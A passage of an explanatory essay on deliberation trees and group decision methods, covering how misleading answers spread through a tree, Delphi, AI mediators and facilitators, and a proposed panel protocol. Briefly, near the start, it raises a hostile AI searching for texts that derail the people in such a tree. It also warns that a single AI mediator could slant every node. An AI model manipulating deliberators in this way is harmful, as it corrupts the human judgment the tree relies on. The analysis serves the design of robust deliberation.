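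In the vaccine example, the claim "doctors are experimenting on the poor" could survive ten summaries, since any reader could reconstruct it from a few words. The estimate "about 1 in 5,000, though it could be three times that" would probably be shortened to "about 1 in 5,000" by the third summary.

A participant in the same discussion argued that people have produced very few texts that reliably derail a reader, so a tree of people left to itself may not produce many either. A critic asked whether this assumed that nobody outside the tree, such as a hostile AI, was searching for such texts. That assumption seems unsafe for a tree that decides something important.

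### How fast a misleading answer can spread

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what selection can do. Each person reads ten answers and returns one of them. At the bottom of the tree, 0.1 percent of answers are misleading, and they occur independently.

Suppose first that a misleading answer always wins, meaning that anyone who reads one returns it. If a share *p* of the answers at one level are misleading, the share at the next level up is the chance that at least one of ten is:

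1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

Suppose instead that a misleading answer is only three times as likely to be passed on as any other. A reader with one misleading answer and nine others returns the misleading one with probability 3/(3 + 9), or a quarter. Without that advantage, the probability would be a tenth. So as long as misleading answers are rare, their share grows 2.5-fold per level.

| Levels above the bottom | Misleading answer always wins | Three times as likely to be passed on |
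|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 63% | 1.5% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 9% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 83% |

In general, if each person reads *n* answers and a misleading one is *w* times as likely to be passed on, its share grows by a factor of

*g* = *nw* / (*w* + *n* − 1)

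per level while it is rare. When *w* is 1, *g* is 1 and nothing grows. With ten answers and an advantage of only 10 percent, *g* is about 1.09, and the share merely doubles over nine levels. The danger therefore depends a great deal on *w*, which nobody has measured for real readers in a tree.

Readers can also check answers before they return them. If checks reject a fraction *r* of the misleading answers, growth falls to *g*(1 − *r*). With *g* at 2.5, this is below 1 only if *r* is more than 60 percent. In a ten-level tree, checks that catch half of the misleading answers at every level let the share rise from 0.1 percent at the bottom to about 0.7 percent at the top. Checks that catch 70 percent reduce it to less than 0.01 percent.

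That last figure assumes that each reader has an independent chance of noticing the problem. If all readers instead catch the same 70 percent of misleading answers and miss the other 30 percent, the answers they miss spread at the full rate, and the top node gets a misleading answer about 57 percent of the time. A single-person tree is close to this case, since an argument that fools one Ana will fool all of them. Mixed trees have an advantage here because people differ in what they fall for.

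In another respect the model is too pessimistic. Ana combines answers to different subquestions instead of picking one answer out of ten, and some ways of combining them shrink errors. If a parent averages ten estimates and one is 50 points too high, the average is 5 points too high, and after another level of averaging the error is half a point. A majority vote also suppresses a rare mistake. The answers to worry about are those that a reader adopts whole, such as a vivid story, a consideration that seems to trump everything else, or, in Wentworth's example, a claim that the top node urgently needs to know something.

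The same arithmetic applies to good answers. If one node in a thousand finds the flaw in a famous safety study, and readers recognize the point when they see it, the discovery will reach the top. Finding and passing up such rare discoveries is much of the reason for building a large tree, so a designer can't simply make all answers harder to pass on. The result depends on the gap between how often checks reject misleading answers and how often they reject sound ones. Suppose both kinds start with the threefold advantage, and readers reject 70 percent of the misleading answers and 20 percent of the sound ones. The share of misleading answers then falls by a quarter at each level, while the share of sound ones doubles.

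### Shared aims, free labor and experiments

The replies to Wentworth pointed to three things that might stop this kind of selection. Dai's first point, that copies share aims, should mean fewer deliberately misleading answers at the bottom of the tree. In the model, though, the starting share of misleading answers matters less than how fast it grows. If only 0.01 percent of answers start out misleading, an answer that always wins needs only one more level to spread everywhere. With the threefold advantage, the share at the top of a ten-level tree falls from 83 percent to about 29 percent, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. Shared aims would help more if they also made readers more willing to drop an answer they liked.

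Another participant developed Dai's point about free labor, asking what would happen if 90 or 99 percent of the work went into designing incentives, watching other nodes and training people to reason well, and only the rest into the question itself. No human organization could devote that much of its labor to such tasks. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this extra work too, and that each part of that work looked about as hard as the alignment problem it was meant to help solve.

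Low-effort checking probably helps more than Wentworth's answer suggests, at least in a mixed tree. In the model, one reader who catches 40 percent of misleading answers is not enough to stop the spread, but two such readers with unrelated blind spots are, because together they would catch 64 percent. A second copy of the same reader might add almost nothing. Checkers also report in writing like everyone else, so their parent has to judge objections the same way as answers, and a misleading objection can also persuade the parent.

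In the third reply, a participant suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable to selection because nobody in it runs experiments, and proposed filling it with people in a science lab who could test many of the subquestions. Wentworth agreed that this would be a large improvement. In the model, a test that catches 99 percent of misleading answers would be needed only once every five levels, because 2.5⁵ is about 98.

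Wentworth also pictured the tree as a society of Wentworths. Wentworth guessed that most of them would politely refuse to take part in a bureaucracy, but that given more freedom they would form small teams, argue on forums and offer bounties for solutions. Without experiments, they would spend a huge share of their effort finding other ways to check their ideas against reality, though what people already know holds far more evidence than any single experiment. Wentworth did not expect selection to cripple this society, because its members would be watching for it. But Wentworth distrusted that conclusion, since most people probably believe a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

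Participants in Ana's tree can check an estimate of lasting harm against earlier trials, but they have no comparable way to check whether payment exploits the poor. Misleading answers will therefore go uncorrected longest in the part of the city's question that concerns values.

### One persuasive person in many places

The level-by-level model applies to people as well as answers. Suppose twenty people fill equal numbers of places in a mixed tree, and one of them is a radio host who wins over anyone who reads him. He writes 5 percent of the answers at the bottom. One level up, each reader sees ten answers and has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance of seeing at least one of his, so he shapes about 40 percent of the answers there. By the same calculation, he shapes 99 percent of the answers two levels up.

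Few people are that persuasive. But if readers are only three times as likely to pass on the host's answers as anyone else's, his share still goes from 5 percent to 12, then 25, then 47 percent after three levels, which is far more than a group of twenty would agree to give him. His share rises again every time someone in the tree chooses which answers to return, whereas a forceful panel member with a fixed weight of 0.6 keeps that weight however many panels there are.

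Meetings have some natural protections against a man like this. He can sit at only one table, he gets tired, and the others gradually learn his tricks. A tree with 1.1 billion nodes has about 55 million copies of him, and none of them is tired. The readers are new copies too, so although Ana might see through his stories by their third conversation, the copy of her who reads his answer has no earlier conversations to learn from.

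A larger tree doesn't average this out, because the host's habits are the same everywhere. If he likes to settle doubts with a moving story about one patient, he will do so in each of his 55 million nodes, and he would still fill 5 percent of the tree if it had only a thousand nodes. Asking more questions per node makes the problem worse. If each reader saw twenty answers instead of ten, 64 percent of readers would see at least one of his, compared with 14 percent if each saw three.

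Recruiting more people slows the spread of the host's influence only slightly. With a hundred participants instead of twenty, he fills 1 percent of the nodes. If he always prevails, he shapes about 10 percent of answers one level up, 63 percent two levels up and nearly all three levels up, so having five times as many participants delays him by about one level.

None of this shows that the host's influence is undue. He might win because he reasons well, and his copies may disagree with each other, since they have answered different questions from different evidence. But any leaning he has, such as toward action or caution, recurs in all his answers, and his fluency makes each one more persuasive. A tree made only of copies of the host would have the same leaning at every node and nobody who is put off by his stories.

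### Can people reflect without persuading each other?

Christiano discussed a broader version of this problem in a 2021 essay about how people might work out what they want in a world with powerful AI. The essay contrasts deliberation, which includes learning from each other and resolving disagreements, with competition, which includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Competition favors whatever beliefs spread best. Christiano hoped to separate the two by having AI systems compete on people's behalf. People could then take their time deciding what they believed, without the winners of the competition deciding for them.

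Christiano acknowledged that persuasion spoils this neat division. Two people, Alice and Bob, need to talk to settle their differences, because each knows things the other doesn't and because people who take a view seriously often find the best arguments for it. But talking also gives Alice a reason to filter what she tells Bob and to play on his fears. If each expects the other to get better at this, both have a reason to rush. Christiano saw no clean answer and expected a messy outcome.

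In the essay, Alice and Bob could split up and think separately, perhaps for a very long time. But they would learn nothing from each other in the meantime, and either might come back with hostile intentions. Christiano suggested several exotic fixes, one of which was to share details of what had happened to them while apart. This is ordinary in a tree because every question and answer is in writing, so Bob can show Alice how he reached his view, including the arguments he read and rejected.

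Participants in a mixed tree could also agree early on not to manipulate each other. Dai remarked that in a sane civilization many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, and that almost nobody was. People agree to fair terms more readily before they know who will have the upper hand, so participants could settle the limits on influence before they learn who will sit near the top. Any limit will still disadvantage someone. Christiano noted of such limits in general that they hurt people whose positions sound best in a shouting match, and those people may resist.

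Too much suspicion also does harm. A commenter on the essay worried that persuasion could become so powerful that Alice would have no way to tell whether Bob was thinking in good faith. Small groups whose members trusted each other could go on deliberating, but nobody outside would dare to listen to their conclusions. A reader in a tree who discards every convincing answer from a stranger likewise stops discoveries from spreading along with the misleading answers.

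Dai's more basic objection was that people may deliberate as well as they do only because of competition. On this view, the reasoning norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Beliefs also work partly as signals, so without outside pressure the norms might drift like clothing fashions. Christiano agreed that competition provides a sanity check and found it scary to lose, since a community with badly dysfunctional habits of thought would normally fall behind others with more accurate views. But Christiano saw little evidence that large numbers of people would go wrong permanently.

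They also put rough numbers on the disagreement. Dai thought that bad deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10 percent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent from harder ones. Competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. No available evidence could settle which guess is closer, but even on Christiano's figures, the problem deserved far more work than it was getting.

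A deliberation tree is almost completely shielded from competition, since its members have no customers to lose and no rivals to fear. Dai's worry therefore applies fully, because a tree of copies of someone with bad habits of thought could go on indefinitely without correction. The copies also bring the habits of people who did compete. Dai observed elsewhere in the exchange that much of what people think and say comes from a wish to look clever or loyal, and it is unclear how they would reason with nothing left to win. The available substitutes for competition are tests against known facts and readers who think differently, so it is risky to protect Ana from everyone else's arguments, even if some of them are manipulative.

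A partial shield would let Ana think the question through alone before she reads what others think. She could then compare their reasons with her own, which should make a merely gripping argument less effective. But the hidden-profile experiments suggest that people who have already formed a preference judge facts that contradict it too harshly. With two copies of Ana, a designer can try both orders, so that one reads Ben's argument first and the other reads it after a day of working alone. If the argument persuades only the first, either she was easily led or the second had become stubborn, and the designer would have to look at their reasons to find out which.

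Christiano thought the main danger in the avoidable failures was that people could lock in a poor view before they had a chance to outgrow it, and he favored restricting some kinds of binding commitment. A city can follow that advice without solving the problem of persuasion. It can approve the vaccine trial for a limited number of volunteers, then put the question again to fresh copies in a tree with different seating, with someone else writing the first subquestions.

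## Setting the rules of exchange

After choosing the panels and the questions, a designer has to decide what panelists may learn about each other's answers, and when. Having panelists write their answers privately before they talk is easy and fairly well supported by evidence. Showing them each other's estimates is riskier than it looks. Discussion works best in several small groups that are kept separate. AI mediators and facilitators have produced mixed results.

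Suppose five panelists estimate how many of every 10,000 volunteers in the vaccine trial would suffer lasting harm. Their first estimates are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12. The man who once lived on trial payments gives the 12, because he knows that volunteers hide health problems to pass the screening. The average is 4 and the median is 2.

### Writing before talking

In Anderson and Kilduff's math teams, the first answer spoken usually became the team's answer. Private written answers prevent this and record what each person thought before anyone influenced them. The best-studied procedure that starts with private written answers is the Delphi method, which Dalkey tested in an extensive set of experiments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute (*The Delphi Method*, 1969).

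In a Delphi exercise, the experts never meet. Each answers a questionnaire alone, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, sometimes with the experts' reasons. The experts then answer again. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the median or average of the final answers as the group's answer.

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the Delphi trials in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups did better than simply pooling individual answers in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They did not consistently beat other structured procedures, so having a structure may matter more than which method is used.

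The count doesn't show how large the advantage was, and some trials found none. In 1973 Gustafson and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that someone of a given height or weight was a man. Delphi did no better than discussion or separate work, and second estimates were sometimes worse than first ones. Armstrong (1999), introducing the review, notes that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions, which makes it hard to tell which parts of Delphi improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright add that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method.

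The nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven developed around 1970, brings people into the same room but limits when they talk.

1. Everyone writes down ideas in silence.
2. Each person in turn reads out one idea, and someone lists it where all can see, until nobody has any left.
3. The group discusses each idea, mainly to clarify it.
4. Everyone ranks the ideas privately.
5. Someone adds up the rankings.

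Delphi leaves open how to combine panelists' lists of subquestions in a deliberation tree, because lists have no median. With the nominal group technique, panelists can merge their lists and rank the result. Delbecq and Van de Ven argued that the technique gets more information out of people than ordinary discussion does.

Nominal grouping seems most vulnerable during the conversation before the vote. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, found that even slight negativity could significantly change the final vote. If one negative remark can make a subquestion lose the vote, it makes sense to collect written objections to every item, so that none loses just because it was the only one criticized.

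Writing first has a drawback, because people who have committed to an answer tend to judge contrary facts too harshly, as the hidden-profile experiments showed. A designer can reduce this problem by asking participants for relevant facts before asking for an estimate.

### What panelists see of each other's numbers

Once the five have written their estimates, they could compare them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students in groups of twelve. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the police registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They never talked to each other and gained nothing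 by agreeing.

When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the groups became hardly any more accurate. These students still grew more confident than those who had seen no estimates.

A simple identity explains how this can happen. For any set of estimates,

collective error = average individual error − diversity.

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each estimate and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average.

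Suppose the true rate of harm is 7 per 10,000. The panel's average of 4 is off by 3, so the collective error is 9. The average individual error is 25.4 and the diversity is 16.4. If everyone then moves halfway toward the average, to 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 8, the average individual error falls to 13.1 and the diversity to 4.1, but the collective error is still 9. A parent node that receives these estimates would probably trust them more than the originals, though their average is no more accurate. A true rate of 10 would also now lie outside the panel's range.

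The choice of average also matters. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometer, but the ordinary average of the students' first guesses was 2,644 because a few people guessed far too high. The median was 130, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, was 132. Across all the questions, Lorenz and colleagues found that the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in 77 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary average. On questions where people can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, a designer should use the median or the geometric mean. For the panel of five, these are 2 and about 2.7.

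Panelists could also tell each other how sure they are. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed 59 people the opinions and confidence of others on 15 factual questions. Their model, based on how participants revised their opinions, implies that a group's opinions can split as well as converge. Since confidence is often misleading, it seems safer to record it for the designer but not show it to the other panelists.

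### When one person is at the center

Exchanging numerical estimates can help if everyone has about the same influence. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, put people in groups of 40 and gave them three chances to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar. In thirteen groups, each person saw the average estimate of four others. In another thirteen, each arranged as a star, one person saw the average of everyone's estimates and the other 39 saw only that person's estimate.

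In the equal groups, the error of the average answer fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations. It fell in twelve of the thirteen groups, while people working alone barely improved when they revised their answers, from 0.69 to 0.68. The groups probably improved because people further from the truth revised their answers more, which gave the accurate people slightly more influence.

The star groups followed the person at the center. The error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. Choosing a better person for the center would have been hard, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another. Past accuracy may be a better guide when all the questions concern one subject, such as infectious disease.

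Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed data from 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralization depends on the distribution of their initial estimates, so centralization alone is not enough to predict the result.

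A conversation can behave like a star network even when everyone can talk to everyone else. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) assigned 4,000 people to groups of twenty that either exchanged numerical estimates or chatted for three minutes. Neither format clearly helped overall. The average estimate became more accurate in 45 percent of the groups that exchanged numbers and 54 percent of those that chatted. The paper also reanalyzed earlier data, in which exchanging numbers had helped 61 percent of the time, so the benefit found in the 2017 experiment is not dependable.

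The effect of chatting depended on φ, the share of the group that started on the same side of the average as the truth. Discussion improved the average 69 percent of the time when φ was above one half and 40 percent of the time when it was below. φ made little difference when people exchanged numbers instead.

This happens because one member usually dominates a discussion. A group was more likely to improve if its most talkative member started on the same side of the group's average as the correct answer, and talkativeness was almost unrelated to accuracy. If every member is equally likely to dominate, φ is the chance that the dominant member pulls the group toward the correct answer.

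Suppose one member of the vaccine panel gets 60 percent of the weight and the other four share the rest equally. The panel's answer is then halfway between the five-member average of 4 and that member's own estimate. If the true rate is 2, four of the five members would pull the answer toward it if given the extra weight, so φ is 0.8. If the true rate is 7, only the former trial volunteer would, so φ is 0.2.

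Counting how often groups improve makes domination look better than it is. With a true rate of 2, the panel starts with an error of 2. Depending on who dominates, the error becomes 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 or 6, which still averages 2 because the one large increase cancels the four improvements. With a true rate of 7, the average error rises from 3 to 3.4. In the model, if influence is unrelated to accuracy, the possible answers average out to the original one. Letting somebody dominate therefore cannot reduce the expected error, and a discussion has to bring out new facts or reasons to be worth having.

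### Several small discussions

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found large benefits from discussion in small groups when they pooled the results. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. They then formed groups of five, had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions, and finally answered alone again.

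The researchers had complete data for 280 groups. The average of four groups' answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Answers to questions that people had not discussed improved by less than 3 percent, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the lower error.

Discussion brought people within a group closer together but moved the groups further apart, in effect polarizing them. Averaging across several groups canceled much of the error. The average of five revised answers from five different groups was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first answers. A designer with twenty people should therefore prefer four separate panels of five to one panel of twenty. But this works only if the panels make different mistakes. If every panel leans toward approving the vaccine trial for the same reasons, discussion may push them all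 the same way, and averaging will not help.

People's private answers after discussion were also more accurate overall than the answers their groups agreed on. A panel can benefit from talking without reaching consensus, and a parent node can take the median of what its members write down afterward.

These results are much better than those from the chatrooms. Five people talking face to face may exchange reasons more easily than twenty strangers typing at once. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated sharing arguments as the most important part of reaching agreement, at 7.7 out of 10. But they also rated following whoever sounded confident at 6 to 7, so confident speakers can sway small groups too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also used small panels, with three or four human judges each, to keep the process efficient. It cites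 a finding that small groups are more likely than large ones to reach correct conclusions.

### Taking the author out of the answer

Removing names and titles limits the effect of rank but also deprives the reader of some evidence. A note on how each person learned a fact partly replaces that evidence. Delphi combines anonymity with repeated rounds and controlled feedback, so its results do not show how much anonymity contributes. Anonymity may also add to polarization, as Sia and colleagues' study of online groups suggested.

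Writing style is harder to remove. An AI could rewrite every answer in the same plain language, so that the surgeon's practiced prose has no advantage over the former volunteer's. But it could drop a caveat or soften an objection, so each author should approve the new version before anyone else reads it.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested in 2024, goes further by keeping people in small groups from reading each other's words. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts several possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows people the winning statements. They rank these, criticize the winner, and then choose between it and a revised version.

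Participants endorsed these statements more than those human mediators wrote, and the groups were less divided afterward. Most of the machine's advantage came from the simulated election. Participants rarely reported any pressure to adopt a particular view. These results are good evidence that the method finds statements people like, but they do not show that the statements are more accurate, since the questions had no correct answers.

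The mediator could easily become the new dominant participant, because everything people learn about each other passes through it. A forceful panelist influences one panel, but a designer would probably use the same AI model throughout the tree, so any slant would recur at every node. The mediator would also have more control than the facilitator of an ordinary Delphi exercise. Even that facilitator's skill can make a dramatic difference to whether the exercise succeeds, according to *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an OTexts textbook.

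The available tests are partly reassuring. The Habermas Machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, though its revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight. The researchers also found no sign that bias in the statements had shifted people's opinions. But they studied groups of at most five, who could compare a statement with their own views, and it is much harder to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions is fair. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English. Participants could also exaggerate their views to pull the statement toward them.

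One proposed way to handle larger numbers looks much like a deliberation tree. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check than one enormous summary. However, an unusual but correct opinion may be lost during the three rounds of searching for common ground.

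In a tree, a designer can measure the mediator's influence directly. The designer gives the same five opinions to two different AI models and compares the statements, then keeps the model fixed and replaces one person's opinion with its opposite. If changing the model alters the statement more than changing the opinion does, the mediator has more influence than that member. A parent that reads the original opinions alongside the statement can also catch omissions.

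A mediator that seeks common ground is unsuitable for the estimate of harm, and a plain list of facts is safer. The former volunteer's knowledge about the screening is valuable because the others don't share it, and a statement that all five would endorse at the start would probably leave it out.

### Facilitators

A facilitator lets people talk to each other but tries to improve the conversation, for example by summarizing or by inviting quiet members to speak. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitation on 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Every member knew some facts that the others lacked, and a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate.

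After each message, an AI model scored how helpful it would be to summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the best option scored above 70 out of 100, the AI wrote a message that did it. The AI had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer. In some groups everyone saw the messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator. Both kinds of groups were correct 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.6 percent for groups without a facilitator.

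*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reported an earlier experiment that found no such improvement. 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a one-time message encouraging people to share what they knew, some had another participant as facilitator, and some had an AI that posted at least every 90 seconds.

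The AI got groups to mention about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the AI, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. But the groups with the AI chose the best city only 23 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for unaided groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Groups with human facilitators did no better than unaided groups, at 30 percent.

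The AI facilitator improved sharing, but the groups failed mainly at using what they had shared. Many had enough facts to choose correctly and still didn't. If each group had just counted the points its members raised for and against each city, 63 percent of the groups with an AI facilitator and 60 percent of the groups without help would have chosen correctly.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
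|---|---|---|
| Members' starting information | Favored the same wrong city | Favored a different candidate for each member |
| When the AI posted | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| What the AI did | Invited contributions, kept track of pros and cons | Summarized, encouraged quiet members, argued for alternatives |
| Counted as correct | A majority chose the best option | All members chose the best option |
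| Correct without facilitation | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with AI facilitation | 23% | 56.5% |

Any of these differences, or the newer AI model in the second experiment, might explain the results. The starting information is an especially plausible explanation. When each of three people favors a different candidate, one of them presumably favors the right one, and nobody faces a united majority. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that a task in which everyone starts with the same wrong preference would be harder.

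Their measure of success also rewards agreement. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and some of the improvement may have come from persuading a last holdout in groups where two members already had the right answer. Unanimity is useful for a hiring committee but less useful for a node in a tree, which can send up a majority's answer. Agreement could also do harm on a question of values.

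The evidence supports using a facilitator to find out what quiet members know, but not yet relying on one to make a panel weigh those facts properly. Giving the facts to a fresh copy addresses that problem more directly.

Whether the facilitator writes to the group or to individuals seems to matter less. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private facilitators and 1.7 for groups without facilitation. Groups with private facilitators made just as many correct choices as those with a shared one, but participants preferred the shared facilitator. Some disliked that the private facilitators sent different messages to different people. The shared version also makes it easier for a designer to check what each panelist was told.

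### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A designer might appoint a devil's advocate to stop a group from agreeing too quickly. In Córdova's experiment, most groups with an AI facilitator received a devil's advocate message, but they also received summaries and encouragement, so the experiment doesn't show how much the dissent contributed.

Someone who really disagrees is probably more useful than an assigned devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that real dissenters stimulated more original thinking than people playing the part. Listeners can dismiss an assigned objection as role-play, and the advocate may not know the best arguments for a view they don't hold. But assigning the role ensures that somebody speaks, whereas a real dissenter may stay silent.

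Committees often have to appoint a devil's advocate because nobody in the room disagrees. If private answers show that all five panelists favor a vaccine trial, the designer of a deliberation tree can instead look for an opponent among the other participants and add a copy of that person to the panel. Writing anonymously should also help dissenters be candid. If no participant disagrees, an assigned advocate is still worth trying.

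Either kind of dissent can go wrong if it targets only the leading answer. Burton's finding about negativity suggests that an attack on one option can defeat it even if the alternatives are no better. A fairer rule is to ask every panelist for the best objection to each option. For an estimate, this means the best reason the true figure might be higher and the best reason it might be lower.

### A protocol for a panel of five

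The following protocol combines these rules for the question about lasting harm. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The clerk is an AI model that organizes text, and separate software collects the estimates.

| Step | What happens | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Briefing | The parent sends the question and a few sentences about the wider decision. | The panelists don't know the parent's view or who else is on the panel. |
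| 2. Facts | Each panelist lists relevant facts and how they learned them. | No panelist sees another's list. |
| 3. First estimate | Each panelist gives an estimate and says how sure they are. | Neither the clerk nor the other panelists see either. |
| 4. Shared list | The clerk merges the lists, states each fact once in plain language, and asks each panelist to check their own facts. | The panelists don't see names, titles or how many people listed a fact. |
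| 5. Discussion | Panelists ask and answer questions in writing. Each gives the best reason for a higher figure and for a lower one. The clerk invites facts that nobody has mentioned. | Messages carry no names, and nobody may mention their own estimate. |
| 6. Second estimate | Each panelist answers again, alone. | No panelist sees another's answer. |
| 7. Outside reader | A fresh copy of someone who wasn't on the panel reads the facts and reasons and gives an estimate. | The reader sees none of the panel's estimates. |
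| 8. Report | The parent receives the median, both sets of estimates, the outside reader's estimate, the facts and the unanswered objections. | The parent doesn't know who gave which estimate. |

The panel's first estimates are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12. If the panel stopped there, the median would be 2, and the former volunteer's knowledge would have no effect. An average would count his estimate, but the parent could not tell whether he knew something or had guessed wildly.

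In step 4, everyone reads that volunteers hide health problems to pass the screening, and that the person who reported this saw it in several trials. In step 5, the nurse asks which problems they hide, and the surgeon points out that a blood test would catch some of them. The second estimates are 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so the median is now 5. The outside reader says 6. The parent can see that the panel more than doubled its estimate, and which fact probably caused the change. If the estimates had moved without any new fact or reason, the parent would have grounds to suspect undue influence.

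On whether payment is acceptable, the panelists can follow the same steps but each state a position from 0 (forbid payment) to 1 (allow it). The parent should then receive all five positions and the reasons for them, because a median would hide a disagreement about values. The outside reader's view would count as one more opinion and could not serve as a check.

The protocol needs six people for every node, which would raise a ten-level tree from 1.1 billion copies to about 6.7 billion. Using it only at the top node and the ten below it takes 66 copies. At the top node, where a mistake does the most damage, a designer could run four separate panels and compare their medians. Lower down, a single person can list facts before answering and give reasons on both sides, which adds almost no work.

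## Choosing between one mixed tree and separate trees

Good rules of exchange limit what a forceful member can do to a panel. A designer can go further and give each person a separate tree, so that nobody influences anybody else until the verdicts are in. This protects people's values, but it gives up most of the reason for consulting many people. Whether separate trees are better depends largely on whether anyone can check the answer.

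### Four layouts compared

The table assumes a hundred people, ten levels, ten subquestions per node and, where there are panels, five people on each.

| Layout | Exposure to dominant participants | Access to other people's knowledge | Copies needed | Do each person's values survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate single-person trees | None before the verdicts are combined | None | 111 billion | Yes, each person has a verdict |
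| One person per node | High, since persuasive answers can spread upward | Wide, but people answer only what they are asked | 1.1 billion | Only those of the person at the top |
| Panels polled without talking | Low within a panel, but answers still travel up | Wide, but a vote or median drops what only one member knows | 5.6 billion | Partly, since minority views disappear at each node |
| Panels that talk | High both within panels and between levels | Widest, if members disclose what they know | 5.6 billion, plus time to talk | Partly, and discussion may change them first |

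With one person per node, a designer could choose the person at the top by lot. Landemore (2009), in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, imagines friends lost in a forest who disagree about whether to walk north or northwest. Letting a randomly chosen friend decide would be as fair as voting, so Landemore thinks the main reason to vote is that the majority is more likely to be right. Choosing Ana by lot from a hundred people is fair in the same sense, but it wastes what the other 99 think.

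Separate trees take a lot of work, partly because they duplicate each other's efforts. A commenter on paulfchristiano's definition of HCH pointed out that even one tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. A hundred separate trees would also look up the same earlier vaccine trials a hundred times.

### What different people add

The best-known argument for mixing comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated solvers looking for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved ahead by one of these steps if that led to a higher value, and stopped when none of them did. In a group, each solver started where the last one had stopped, and the search ended when no solver could find a higher value.

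In the experiment that Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability," a group of ten solvers chosen at random reached an average value of 94.5 out of 100, while a group of the ten that did best alone reached 92.6. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

A small example from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how this could work in a tree. Suppose the vaccine trial has four possible plans, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The table shows where people end up from each starting plan.

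| Starting plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ana and Ben together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (25) | B | A | B | D |
| B (50) | B | C | B | D |
| C (75) | D | C | C | D |
| D (100) | D | D | D | D |
| Average points | 75 | 69 | 69 | 100 |

Ana is the best of the three, but she sees no way to improve plan B. If a tree of Anas starts from plan A, it stops at B however many Anas it has. Ben can turn B into C, which Ana can then turn into D. Even Ben and Chloe, who are both worse than Ana, average 81 points together. (Romaniega writes that a group without the best solver cannot outperform it here, which looks like a slip.)

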